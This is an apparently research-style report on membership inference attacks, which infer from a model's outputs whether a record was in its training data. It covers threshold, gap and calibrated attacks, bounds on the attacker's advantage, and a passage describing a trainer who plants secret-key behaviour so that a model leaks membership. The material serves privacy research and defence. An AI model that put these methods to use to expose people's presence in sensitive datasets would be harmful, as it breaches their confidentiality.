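# Membership inference with a single query: how much one prediction reveals about a neural network's training data

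## What does a membership inference attacker see, and how is a guess scored?

In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a record, such as a photograph, a row in a bank's customer file or a patient's scan, and wants to know whether it was in a machine learning model's training set, the examples from which the model learned. The attacker tries to infer this from the model's response to the record. A record that was in the training set is a member, any other record is a non-member, and the model under attack is the target model.

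The harm from revealing membership depends on the training set. Learning that a photograph of a frog belongs to a public image collection does little harm. But if a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who confirms that a person's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) give a similar example in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, and note that the American standards institute NIST and the British data protection regulator ICO treat membership inference attacks as a possible breach of confidentiality.

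They are still sceptical. Most training sets are samples of a population, they argue, so an attacker who finds a match for everything known about Anna may have found somebody else with the same age and postcode. Only a complete census would rule this out, and everyone is a member of a complete census anyway. This argument seems right for an attacker who knows a few of a person's attributes and hopes to infer the rest. It is much weaker for the cancer model, where everyone in the training set shares the sensitive fact, and the three authors accept that revealing membership in such a set can itself violate privacy.

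Researchers also run these attacks on data that contain no secrets, mostly small public pictures of animals and vehicles, because membership is about the least that a model can leak. In *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022) call membership the most significant bit, because an attacker who cannot tell whether a record was in the training set will also fail to reconstruct it from the model.

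### From pooled DNA to machine learning

The problem came out of genetics, where *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that the frequencies of genetic variants in a group can reveal whether a particular person is in it. Studies that look for the genetic roots of a disease compare people with and without it at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where a single letter commonly varies (SNPs). For years, researchers normally published only the frequency of each variant in each group, assuming that these averages hid the individuals.

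Their test needs three numbers at each SNP: how often the variant occurs in the person of interest (0, ½ or 1, since people carry two copies), in the mixture, and in a reference population of similar ancestry. The quantity of interest is

D = |person − reference| − |person − mixture|,

which is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference. One contributor among hundreds barely moves the mixture, so a single D is almost worthless. But the test averages D over all the SNPs and divides by the standard error, which shrinks with the square root of their number. Suppose each D leaned towards the mixture by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Over 500,000 independent SNPs the test statistic would then come out at about 7, which chance practically never produces. In the laboratory the team mixed DNA from known people and picked out every contributor to its large mixtures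 without a false positive, including people who had supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA.

On August 25, 2008, four days before the paper appeared, the US National Institutes of Health removed the aggregate files of individual studies from its public databases because individual profiles had become detectable in them (NIH, 2008). NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* describes the change as a move from open to controlled access, though journals continued to print summary results. NIH noted at the time that the attacker must already have the person's detailed genotype from another source. Membership inference still requires the attacker to have the data being tested.

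Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) extended the question to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They considered it essentially the same problem, except that the attacker has no published frequencies, only an interface that accepts a record and returns a probability for each class. Their attacker first trains several models, which they called shadow models and are referred to here as reference models, on data whose membership is known. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish a model's outputs on its training records from its outputs on other records, and applies that classifier to the target's output. In two of their three ways of finding data for the reference models, the attacker queries the target exactly once per record.

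They tried this on models from Google's and Amazon's commercial training services, testing equal numbers of members and non-members so that blind guessing would be right half the time. For the Google models they reported precision, the share of records called members that really were members. It was 0.503 for a model that predicted income from census data, 0.517 for handwritten digits and 0.657 for Texas hospital stays. For models that sorted shoppers into 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 types, it was 0.505, 0.550, 0.590, 0.860 and 0.935. The first machine learning paper on the subject therefore reported results ranging from near chance to near certainty. Much of the difference, though not all, is associated with how much better each model did on its training records than on new ones.

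Membership inference measures the risk a person takes by letting their record into a model's training set, which is whatever the model reveals about members beyond what it reveals about everyone else. Shokri and colleagues gave a good reason for excluding what a model reveals about everyone. If a model has learned a correlation between a visible trait and a disease, it reveals something about everybody with that trait, including people whose data its makers never used, and no useful model can avoid this.

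### The game

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) describes membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker, so that attacks can be compared. The version below is close to the one in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021).

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population and trains the target model on it.
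2. The challenger flips a fair coin b.
3. If b = 1, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. If b = 0, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population.
4. The attacker receives the record, its correct label and some form of access to the model.
5. The attacker answers 1 for "member" or 0 for "non-member", and wins if the answer equals b.

Papers differ on which value of the coin flip b means that the example is a member of the training set. Yeom and colleagues use b = 0, while Carlini and colleagues use b = 1. From here on, 1 always means member.

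Because the third step draws the fresh record from the same population as the training set, the attacker can't tell from the record alone whether it is a member. Yeom and colleagues show that, before the attacker looks at the model, any given record is equally likely under either outcome of the coin. Any success the attacker has must therefore come from the model. If an experiment instead takes its members from one source and its non-members from another, an attack may succeed without consulting the model at all.

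In the ordinary game, the training set, the record and the coin are all random, so the attacker's success rate is an average over records and training runs. A low rate describes a typical record, and a few records may still be highly vulnerable. Mahloujifar and colleagues study a game with a stronger attacker, who chooses the candidate record and knows every other record in the training set, so that only the coin and the randomness of training are left to chance. Because this attacker can choose any record, a limit on its success applies to every record.

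Attackers differ most in the "some form of access" they get in the fourth step. *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2023) defines a single-query adversary that has the record, its label and the model's output on that record, but never sees the model's weights. This restricts only what the attacker gets from the target model, and the attacker may still know and compute a great deal. For example, the adversary of Carlini and colleagues can draw on the same population as the challenger and train hundreds of reference models without querying the target again.

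### Margin and loss

When queried, a neural network that sorts records into k classes computes a raw score for each class, usually called a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all k results. The literature mostly uses two summaries of this output, the margin and the loss. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is the penalty that training is meant to reduce. For classifiers it is normally the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

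With two classes these are the same information in different units. If the margin is m, then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), and so

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)).

The loss always falls as the margin m grows, so "call it a member if the margin is above 2" and "call it a member if the loss is below 0.127" are the same rule. The two scales look very different, though. Margins of −2, 0, 2 and 8 correspond to losses of 2.127, 0.693, 0.127 and 0.0003, so the loss squeezes all the records that the model confidently gets right into a narrow range near zero.

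For more than two classes, the useful quantity is the log-odds of the correct class, φ = log(p / (1 − p)). Since 1 − p is the total probability of the wrong classes, φ equals the score of the correct class minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(score) over the wrong classes. That logarithm is a smoothed maximum, which is at least the highest wrong score and exceeds it by at most log(k − 1) for k classes. So φ lies between m − log(k − 1) and m, where m is the correct score minus the highest wrong score, and φ equals m when there are two classes. Since 1 + e^(−φ) = 1/p, the loss is log(1 + e^(−φ)) for any number of classes.

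A threshold on the loss is therefore a threshold on φ. With two classes it is also a threshold on the margin, but with more classes the margin and φ can differ on which of two records looks more like a member. Take ten classes and a record whose correct class scores 5 while all nine others score 3. Its margin is 2, but p is only 0.45. A second record also scores 5 on the correct class, with one rival at 3.5 and the rest far below. Its margin is smaller, 1.5, yet p is about 0.82 and its loss is much lower. In practice the choice seems to matter little, because Carlini and colleagues found that their attack performed similarly with the margin and with φ. They avoided p and the loss because, when they trained many models and looked at the outputs on a single picture, neither quantity followed a bell curve, while φ roughly did. Gaussian approximations to membership inference rely on that observation.

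### The best possible guess

In an example with invented numbers, the attacker sorts margins into low, middle and high, and knows how often the target produces each on members and on non-members.

| Margin | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 22% |
| Middle | 30% | 32% |
| High | 50% | 46% |

The sensible rule is to guess "member" when the observed output is more likely for a member than for a non-member, and "non-member" otherwise. This is the likelihood ratio test. It amounts to picking the larger column in each row, which here means guessing "member" for high margins and "non-member" everywhere else. *Parameters or Privacy* (2022) proves that no other rule gives a larger membership advantage, which is the attacker's true positive rate (the share of members called members) minus the false positive rate (the share of non-members called members). Tan and colleagues build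 their analysis of the single-query adversary on this result.

A deterministic attacker can be described by the set of outputs for which it answers "member". Its advantage is the probability that a member's output falls in this set minus the probability that a non-member's does. Adding an output to the set changes the advantage by that output's probability for members minus its probability for non-members, so the best set contains exactly the outputs that are more likely for members. A randomised attacker's advantage is an average of the advantages of deterministic attackers, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

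The best set gives the attacker an advantage equal to the sum of all the positive differences. Both columns add up to 100%, so the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones add up to half of the total absolute difference between the columns. This sum is the total variation distance between the two distributions. In the table, the difference is 0.04 in the high row and −0.02 in each of the other two, so the distance is 0.04. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the resulting identity, that the best attacker's advantage equals the total variation distance between what the attacker sees in the two cases.

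The output therefore limits how well any attack can perform. Processing the output can lower that limit or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. Converting the loss to φ is reversible, so it leaves the limit unchanged. Reducing a list of 100 probabilities to a single margin might lower it.

The identity does not specify which two distributions to compare. The table pools all records, and a global threshold attack, which calls every record with a margin above one fixed value a member, works with pooled distributions of this kind. Carlini and colleagues instead take one particular record and compare how models trained with it and models trained without it respond to it. Calibrated attacks are based on this comparison and use reference models to supply the two distributions. The average of the record-by-record distances is never smaller than the pooled distance, and it can be much larger,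 because pooling mixes easy records from outside the training set with hard records from inside it. An attacker may therefore reach the maximum for the pooled comparison and still be far below the maximum for the record-by-record one.

### Accuracy, curves and averages

The attack in the table has a true positive rate of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.46, hence an advantage of 0.04. With a fair coin, the attacker is right on half the true positive rate plus half of one minus the false positive rate, which works out as

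accuracy = (1 + advantage) / 2.

An advantage of 0.04 therefore means 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for someone who guesses without looking at the model. An advantage of 0 means the guesses are no better than chance, and 1 means every guess is correct.

Precision is different from accuracy, though people easily confuse them. Shokri and colleagues' attack on a model trained on location data had a precision of 0.678 and identified 98% of the members. On balanced data, that implies a false positive rate of about 0.47, an advantage of 0.51 and an accuracy of 76%.

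Most attacks compute a score, such as the margin, and compare it with a threshold, which the attacker can move to be stricter or laxer. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Random guessing gives the diagonal, and the advantage at any threshold is the height of the curve above it. The table yields a curve through (0.46, 0.50) and (0.78, 0.80). The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with ties counting half. Here it is 0.521, and random guessing would give 0.5.

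Carlini and colleagues object to accuracy, advantage and AUC because all three average over records. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies membership perfectly for a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right with probability 50.05% for every user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first exposes anyone's membership in the training data.

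Real attacks can go wrong in the same way. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier to 92% test accuracy on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and attacked it with a plain threshold on the loss. The attack was 60% accurate. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which the rule ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, all were non-members. The rule could therefore confidently identify some non-members but not members. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, where the loss threshold scored 0%. This measure shows whether an attack can confidently identify any members. Advantage is still the right measure of how much one output reveals about a record drawn at random, and an attack can do well on either measure and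 badly on the other.

### When members are rare

The fair coin in the second step is a convenience. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, replace it with a coin that comes up "member" with some probability π (they write p), and give the example of an epidemic: the training set is the list of patients whom a hospital admitted with symptoms, and the non-members are the rest of the city. There π is far below one half. Precision then depends on π as well as on the attack:

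precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

If an attacker runs the attack from the table on 10,000 candidates, 100 of whom are members, it labels 50 of the members and 4,554 of the 9,900 non-members as members. Of the 4,604 candidates it labels as members, 50 are members, or 1.1%. Before the query, the attacker could already have put each candidate's chance of being a member at 1%. An attacker who only wanted to be right as often as possible would ignore the model and answer "non-member" every time, for an accuracy of 99%.

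The formula is easier to use in terms of odds: the odds that an accused record is a member equal the odds beforehand times TPR/FPR. Shokri and colleagues' precision of 0.657 on the hospital data corresponds to a ratio of 1.9. If only 1 candidate in 100 were a member, that precision would fall to 1.9%, and even the 0.935 on the shopping data would fall to about 13%. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) criticizes nearly the whole literature for reporting success on equal numbers of members and non-members and then drawing conclusions about risk to real people, including Shokri and colleagues' warning about health-care data.

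Jebreel and colleagues ask for 95% precision when 10% of the candidates are members, which takes a TPR/FPR ratio of 171. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack must therefore catch 17% of the members. When 1 candidate in 100 is a member, the ratio must reach 1,881. Advantage does not measure this ratio. An attack with a true positive rate of 4.1% and a false positive rate of 0.1% has the same advantage (0.04) and accuracy (52%) as the attack in the table, but when 1 candidate in 100 is a member, its precision is 29%, compared with 1.1% for the attack in the table. Strong attacks also lose precision when members are rare. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) re-ran the calibrated attack of Carlini and colleagues with members at 10% of candidates or fewer and with thresholds that an outsider could set. Its precision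 often fell from near-perfect to much lower levels, especially when the target's training included standard measures against overfitting.

The share of members depends on the attacker's list of candidates, though, not on the model. Carlini and colleagues prefer true and false positive rates to precision partly because outsiders usually don't know that share. It isn't always small, either. If an insurer knows that an applicant attended one of two clinics, and that one of them supplied all of its patients' records for training, the insurer starts from even odds. For that insurer, the shopping attack's ratio of 14 would bring precision back to 0.935, while the attack in the table would raise the estimate from 50% to 52%.

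## How does the gap between training and test performance set the attacker's advantage?

Most trained models perform better on their training records than on fresh ones. An attacker can use this difference to guess whether a record was in the training data, with one query and no reference models. Yeom and colleagues worked out how the number of correct guesses depends on the generalization gap, which is the average performance on training records minus the average on fresh records.

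### A floor under the best attack

Suppose the loss on any record lies between 0 and some bound B. The attacker queries the model on the record, computes the loss, and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B and "member" otherwise, so a lower loss makes "member" more likely. Yeom and colleagues prove (their Theorem 2) that this attacker's advantage equals the generalization gap in loss divided by B.

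1. By definition, the advantage is P("member" given a member) − P("member" given a non-member).
2. Each of these probabilities is one minus the probability of the opposite answer, so the advantage is also P("non-member" given a non-member) − P("non-member" given a member).
3. The attacker answers "non-member" with probability loss/B. Averaged over records and training runs, the advantage is therefore (mean loss of non-members − mean loss of members)/B.
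4. In the game, a non-member is a fresh draw from the population and a member is a random training record. The two means are therefore the test loss and the training loss, and their difference is the gap.

The proof requires no assumption about the training algorithm or the shape of the losses. It also holds for one fixed model, if the training loss is that model's average loss over its own training data.

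Answering "non-member" with probability loss/B, where B is the upper bound on the loss, is equivalent to drawing a random threshold between 0 and B and giving that answer when the loss exceeds it. The gap between average test and training loss, divided by B, is therefore the average advantage over all thresholds, and some fixed threshold must do at least as well. The result is weak when B is large. If nearly all losses are below 1 but B is 100, almost every random threshold is above nearly all the losses and barely separates members from non-members. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

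It applies best to the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so B = 1. The attacker then answers "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. This is called the gap attack, and its advantage is training accuracy minus test accuracy. One of the shopping models of Shokri and colleagues classified 99.9% of its training records and 65.9% of fresh ones correctly, so the gap attack has an advantage of 0.34 against it and is right 67% of the time. The attacker needs only the predicted class, so hiding or rounding the model's probabilities does not protect against this attack.

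*Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics* (Bentley, Gibney and colleagues, 2020) proves which rule is most accurate for an attacker who sees only whether the prediction is right and knows the model's training accuracy, its test accuracy and the share of members among the candidates. When half the candidates are members, the best rule is the gap attack. If members are rare enough, it is to answer "non-member" every time. For this shopping model, that happens when fewer than about 40% of the candidates are members.

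The argument also extends beyond losses. *Why Train More?* (2023) proves that any bounded function of the model and the record yields an attack. The attack's advantage is proportional to the difference between the function's average over models trained with the record and its average over models trained without it. A margin clipped to a fixed range would be one such function.

### When errors follow a bell curve

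An attacker who knows how the errors are distributed can apply the likelihood ratio test instead of a random threshold. Yeom and colleagues do this for models that predict a number, such as a drug dose. Their Theorem 3 assumes that the error, the true value minus the prediction, follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Its standard deviation is σ_S on training records and a larger σ_D on fresh ones. Both bell curves have the same centre, so the attacker should answer "member" when the error is close to zero. The two curves cross where the size of the error is

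σ_D · √(2 ln r / (r² − 1)), with r = σ_D / σ_S,

and the advantage of the attacker who uses this point as the threshold is

erf(r·u) − erf(u), with u = √(ln r / (r² − 1)).

Here erf(x/√2) is the probability that a Gaussian variable falls within x standard deviations of its mean. The formula gives these values:

| σ_D / σ_S | Members called members | Non-members called members | Advantage | Accuracy |
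|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 70.5% | 65.9% | 0.046 | 52.3% |
| 1.5 | 77.3% | 57.9% | 0.194 | 59.7% |
| 2 | 82.6% | 50.3% | 0.323 | 66.1% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 17.1% | 0.798 | 89.9% |

When the ratio of test error spread to training error spread is close to 1, the attacker's advantage is about 0.48 times the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1. If a model's errors spread 1% wider on fresh records than on training records, the advantage is only about 0.005.

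People who publish a model often report a single standard error, so the attacker may not know σ_D. Yeom and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at σ_S, which the crossing point approaches as the two spreads become equal. This reduces the advantage only slightly. It is still 0.046 at a ratio of 1.1, and it falls from 0.32 to 0.30 at a ratio of 2.

To test the theory, they fitted ridge regressions and decision trees to gene expression in 120 rat eye tissue samples, the warfarin doses of 4,819 patients, and 2,416 Netflix users' ratings of one film. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. When the attacker knew the spreads of both the training and test errors, the measured advantage agreed with the formula. When the attacker knew only the training spread, σ_S, the attack did much better than the formula predicts. The training errors deviated somewhat from a Gaussian,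 with a much higher peak at zero, which a tighter threshold exploits.

The team then attacked convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, trained on 8,750 handwritten digits (MNIST) or on 7,500 small pictures in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The attacker made one query and answered "member" if the loss was below the average training loss, which developers often publish. This identified more than 99% of the members, with a precision of 0.505 on MNIST, 0.694 on CIFAR-10 and 0.874 on CIFAR-100. On balanced data, the advantages were about 0.02, 0.55 and 0.85, or accuracies of about 51%, 78% and 92%. For nearly all members to fall below the average, a few badly fitted records must be pulling it up, so these losses were also far from Gaussian. The reference-model attack of Shokri and colleagues had higher precision, 0.72 to 0.74 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.99 on CIFAR-100.

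### Why the gap is no ceiling

A small gap does not make a model safe, because the gap compares two averages while the attacker sees individual outputs. For example, a classifier could have a loss of 0.3 on every member, and a loss of 0.1 on half of non-members and 0.5 on the other half. All of these predictions are correct, since a loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half of the probability. The gaps in accuracy and average loss are both zero, yet an attacker who sees the loss can always tell members from non-members.

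Theorem 4 of Yeom and colleagues extends the point to a whole training procedure. They alter a learner so that it still generalizes well but reveals membership almost perfectly to an attacker who colludes with the trainer. The two share k secret keys. Each key defines two pseudorandom functions, which look random but can be computed by anyone holding the key. F turns a record x into a meaningless input, and G turns x into a class. The altered model answers like the original everywhere except at the inputs F(x) made from its training records, where it answers G(x).

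To test a record, the attacker queries the model at F(x) for each key and answers "member" if every reply matches G(x). Members always pass. A non-member passes only by luck, which with ten classes and three keys happens once in a thousand times. In general the advantage is

1 − μ − 2^(−mk),

where m is the number of bits in a class label and μ is the tiny probability that a fresh draw happens to be in the training set already. The gap barely moves, because ordinary records almost never coincide with one of the scrambled inputs.

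A neural network can't be told what to answer at chosen inputs, so the team added the scrambled inputs and their labels to the training data, using three keys. Test accuracy fell by 0.014 on MNIST, 0.047 on CIFAR-10 and 0.031 on CIFAR-100. In networks above a certain size, the accomplice's advantage was at least 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at least 0.98 on CIFAR-100. The larger MNIST networks had gaps of less than 0.02 between training and test accuracy.

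This attacker needs a dishonest trainer and is not a single-query adversary, because it sends several secret queries and never the record itself. But attacks have also done better than the gap attack on models that nobody tampered with. The location model of Shokri and colleagues classified all of its training records and 67.3% of fresh ones correctly, so the gap attack has an advantage of 0.33. Their attack reached 0.51. Bentley and colleagues compare precision for all nine of those models. For the shopping model with 100 types, the gap attack has a precision of 0.603 and the reference-model attack 0.935. For the census model, the digit model and the shopping model with two types, the two attacks differ by less than 0.003. Bentley and colleagues infer that in such cases the reference-model attack gains little information beyond the gap.

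### What does give a ceiling

An upper bound on the attacker's advantage has to come from how much the model depends on each record, which learning theorists call stability. The generalization gap measures stability only on average. If we replace one training record with a fresh one and retrain, the new model has never seen the old record, and its loss on that record is higher, on average, by the generalization gap. The altered learner of Theorem 4 is stable in this averaged sense.

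*On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version called uniform stability. A learner is uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one training record changes the loss on any input by at most β. The paper studies image generators, but its argument covers any attack that compares a score with a fixed threshold.

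1. Take a record x and compare the model trained with it to the model trained without it. By uniform stability, the loss on x differs by at most β.
2. Assume that the score changes at most L times as much as the loss. The score of x then differs by at most L·β.
3. The attack's answer can differ between the two models only if the score of x lies within L·β of the threshold. For every other record, the attacker gives the same answer whether or not the record was in the training set, and so gains nothing.
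4. Assume that the scores are spread out, with a probability density that never exceeds Q. The window around the threshold is 2·L·β wide, so it contains at most a share 2·Q·L·β of the records.

The result is

advantage ≤ 2·Q·L·β.

If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, Q is about 0.4. With L = 1 and β = 0.05, the advantage is then at most 0.04 and the attacker's accuracy at most 52%.

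For heavily trained networks, the bound can easily exceed 1, and then it doesn't limit the attacker's advantage. If the attacker uses the margin of a two-class model as the score, L can be as high as 1 + e^m, where m is the largest margin, because the loss barely changes at large margins. This is 8.4 for a margin of 2 and nearly 3,000 for a margin of 8. If the attacker uses the loss as the score, L = 1, but most scores then crowd together near zero and Q becomes very large.

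The constant β is also hard to determine. Sebag and colleagues derive a value that shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is now the number of training records, for training that clips each record's influence on every update. Their proof compares two training runs that use the same batches and the same noise, and it counts a difference only when a batch contains the removed record. But once the two models have diverged, they also respond differently to the records they share, and the proof omits this effect. The evidence is cleaner for linear regression, where *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) gives an exact formula for the expected gap in loss on a single record. This gap shrinks as 1/n with n training records and is largest for records that have unusual features and are hard to predict.

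The ceiling also applies only to threshold attacks. Suppose a service set the fourth decimal of every probability it reports to an even digit for members and an odd digit for everyone else. Removing a record would barely change the loss on it, so β could be tiny, yet anyone who knew the trick could determine membership from one query. The learner in Theorem 4 avoids the ceiling for a different reason. Removing x completely changes the altered model's answer at F(x), so the learner is not uniformly stable. Differential privacy restricts every attack, because it limits how much any one record can change the distribution of the trained model.

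Sebag and colleagues use their bound to explain why diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, leak more than GANs, which train a generator against a network that tries to spot its fakes. With the same differential privacy guarantee (ε = 10), their attack on MNIST was 58% accurate against the diffusion model and 50% against the GAN. This suggests that the diffusion model leaks more, but the explanation is weaker, because a higher upper bound on leakage does not prove that a model leaks more, and they used a calibrated attack only on the diffusion model.

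### How far above the floor do real attacks get?

Li, Li and Ribeiro (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Supervised Learning via Generalization Gap*, compared seven existing attacks on image classifiers of several designs and on models of shopping and hospital data. Writing g for the accuracy gap and v for the best attack's advantage, they report that g/2 ≤ v ≤ g. But they define advantage as accuracy minus one half, which is half of the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the usual units, the relation is

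g ≤ advantage ≤ 2g.

The gap attack again sets the lower limit. They observed the upper limit but offer no proof of it. The table gives their results with the advantages doubled, and the CIFAR rows are averages over several networks.

| Data | Accuracy gap | Gap attack | Best attack | Best attack ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 2.2 |
| Shopping, 100 types | 0.190 | 0.202 | 0.290 | 1.5 |
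| CIFAR-10 | 0.218 | 0.224 | 0.312 | 1.4 |
| Texas hospital stays | 0.280 | 0.286 | 0.382 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.616 | 0.664 | 1.1 |

The MNIST row slightly exceeds the upper limit, but chance could easily produce that excess with 5,000 test records. The plain loss threshold of Carlini and colleagues exceeds the limit more clearly, with an advantage of 0.20 against a classifier whose gap was at most 0.08, since its test accuracy was 92%. The limit also rules nothing out when the gap is above one half, as on CIFAR-100. It seems best treated as a rule of thumb for the attacks and models that Li and colleagues tried.

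They also changed the gap on purpose, which is better evidence than a correlation across datasets. They trained on blends of two records and added a penalty that pushes the model's outputs on training records towards its outputs on a separate validation set. Test accuracy moved by at most one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 the average gap fell from 0.215 to 0.098 and the best attack's advantage from 0.32 to 0.15. On CIFAR-100 the gap fell from 0.62 to 0.23 and the advantage from 0.64 to 0.27. Training one network design on 30,000 pictures instead of 10,000 also reduced the best advantage, from 0.26 to 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.63 to 0.39 on CIFAR-100.

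All of these figures are averages over records. In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) instead measured how often an attack identifies training records with confidence. They used the calibrated attack of Carlini and colleagues and reported its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where random guessing would also score 0.1%. They trained more than 1,000 networks of a single design on 30,000 CIFAR pictures each and varied the training, mainly through data augmentation, which alters the pictures at random during training.

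| Augmentation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.6% | 23.5 | 19.56% |
| Mirroring | 98.8% | 72.6% | 26.2 | 4.52% |
| Erasing patches | 99.2% | 76.5% | 22.7 | 9.95% |
| Cropping | 95.8% | 84.3% | 11.5 | 0.73% |
| All techniques combined | 94.9% | 89.2% | 5.8 | 0.18% |

The combined recipe improved test accuracy and cut the attack's success about a hundredfold. Across all the networks, success rose with the gap, and Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the gap predicts vulnerability better than test accuracy does. Success varied up to 100-fold among networks with the same test accuracy, and up to 10-fold among those with the same gap. The link between gap and success is still loose. Mirroring produced a wider gap than no augmentation, but the attack was less than a quarter as successful.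 Rahmani and colleagues also attacked one network at six points during its training. At the last three, the gap was 24.2, 24.1 and 23.2 points, while the true positive rate rose from 8.3% to 14.6% and then 18.3%.

Carlini and colleagues reported that models with similar gaps differed up to 100-fold in vulnerability, and that more accurate models were more vulnerable. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that those models had different training sets, and so exposed different records to the attack. That is plausible but untested. Even with the design and data held fixed, Rahmani and colleagues found that among models with the same gap, the more accurate ones tended to be easier to attack.

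Their lowest figures may also understate the risk. Against a network trained with a single automated augmentation recipe, an attacker who used the same recipe for the reference models did up to five times better than one who didn't. Against the network trained with everything combined, copying the recipe made the attack worse. An attacker can always ignore what they know about the target, so the drop shows a weakness in this attack, and a better one might succeed more often.

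The gap still sets a floor on the attacker's advantage for the best-protected network in the table. The gap attack labels 94.9% of the network's members and 89.2% of its non-members as members, which gives an advantage of 0.058 and an accuracy of 53%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the calibrated attack identifies 0.18% of the members, an advantage of 0.0008.

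## Why does a single query usually do little better than a coin flip?

The gap attack uses only whether a prediction is correct, and an attacker who sees the whole margin can do better. Nobody can calculate how much better for most networks, but for a very simple model the calculation takes a page of algebra, and the result depends mainly on one ratio. The following example is an illustrative calculation made for this report, not an experimental result.

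### A classifier that only averages

Each record has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d numerical features x:

x = yμ + noise.

Here μ is a fixed vector of length 2, and the noise consists of d independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two classes form two round clouds whose centres lie 4 apart. To train, the learner multiplies each record's features by its label and averages the results over the n training records:

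w = (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ) / n.

The model predicts the sign of x·w, the dot product of the features and the weights. If it gives the two classes the scores x·w/2 and −x·w/2, the margin is y(x·w), or u·w, where u = yx. Each u is μ plus noise, and w is the average of the u's in the training set.

1. For a non-member, u and w are independent. Both average μ, so the margin averages μ·μ = 4.
2. For a member, w contains u/n, so the margin contains u·u/n. Since u·u averages 4 + d, this part averages (4 + d)/n.
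3. The other n − 1 training records are independent of u and contribute 4(n − 1)/n on average.
4. The member's margin therefore averages 4 + d/n.

Membership adds d/n to the margin on average. The noise in the other training records is unrelated to the noise in u, so their products are positive as often as negative. But if u was a training record, it makes up 1/n of the weights, and multiplying its noise by itself gives d squares that average 1 each.

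The attacker has to detect this addition despite two kinds of variation in the margin. If the learner retrains on fresh data, each weight moves by about 1/√n, and the margin of a fixed record moves by |u|/√n, or about √(d/n). Margins also differ between records, because some lie closer than others to the boundary between the two clouds. The standard deviation of this spread is 2, however much data the learner has.

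With 100 features and 10,000 training records, including a record in the training set adds 0.01 to its margin. That margin also changes by about 0.1 between retrainings, and margins differ by about 2 between records.

### With and without calibration

Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow two bell curves with the same standard deviation, whose centres lie s standard deviations apart. The curves cross halfway between the centres, so the best rule is to answer "member" above that point. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z, the attacker is right with probability Φ(s/2) on members and non-members alike, and

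advantage = 2Φ(s/2) − 1.

For small s this is about 0.4s, because a standard bell curve is 0.399 high at its centre.

A global threshold attack faces both kinds of variation. Their variances add up to 4 + d/n, so its separation is

s = (d/n) / √(4 + d/n).

A calibrated attack judges each record on its own, so the differences between records drop out and only the variation between retrainings remains:

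s ≈ (d/n) / √(d/n) = √(d/n).

The table applies these formulas to 10,000 training records. The last three columns show how often each attacker is right when half the candidates are members.

| Features (d) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap attack | Global threshold | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 | 97.9% | 97.6% | 50.1% | 51.0% | 56.3% |
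| 10,000 | 98.7% | 96.3% | 51.2% | 58.8% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | 99.8% | 92.1% | 53.8% | 76.0% | 84.1% |

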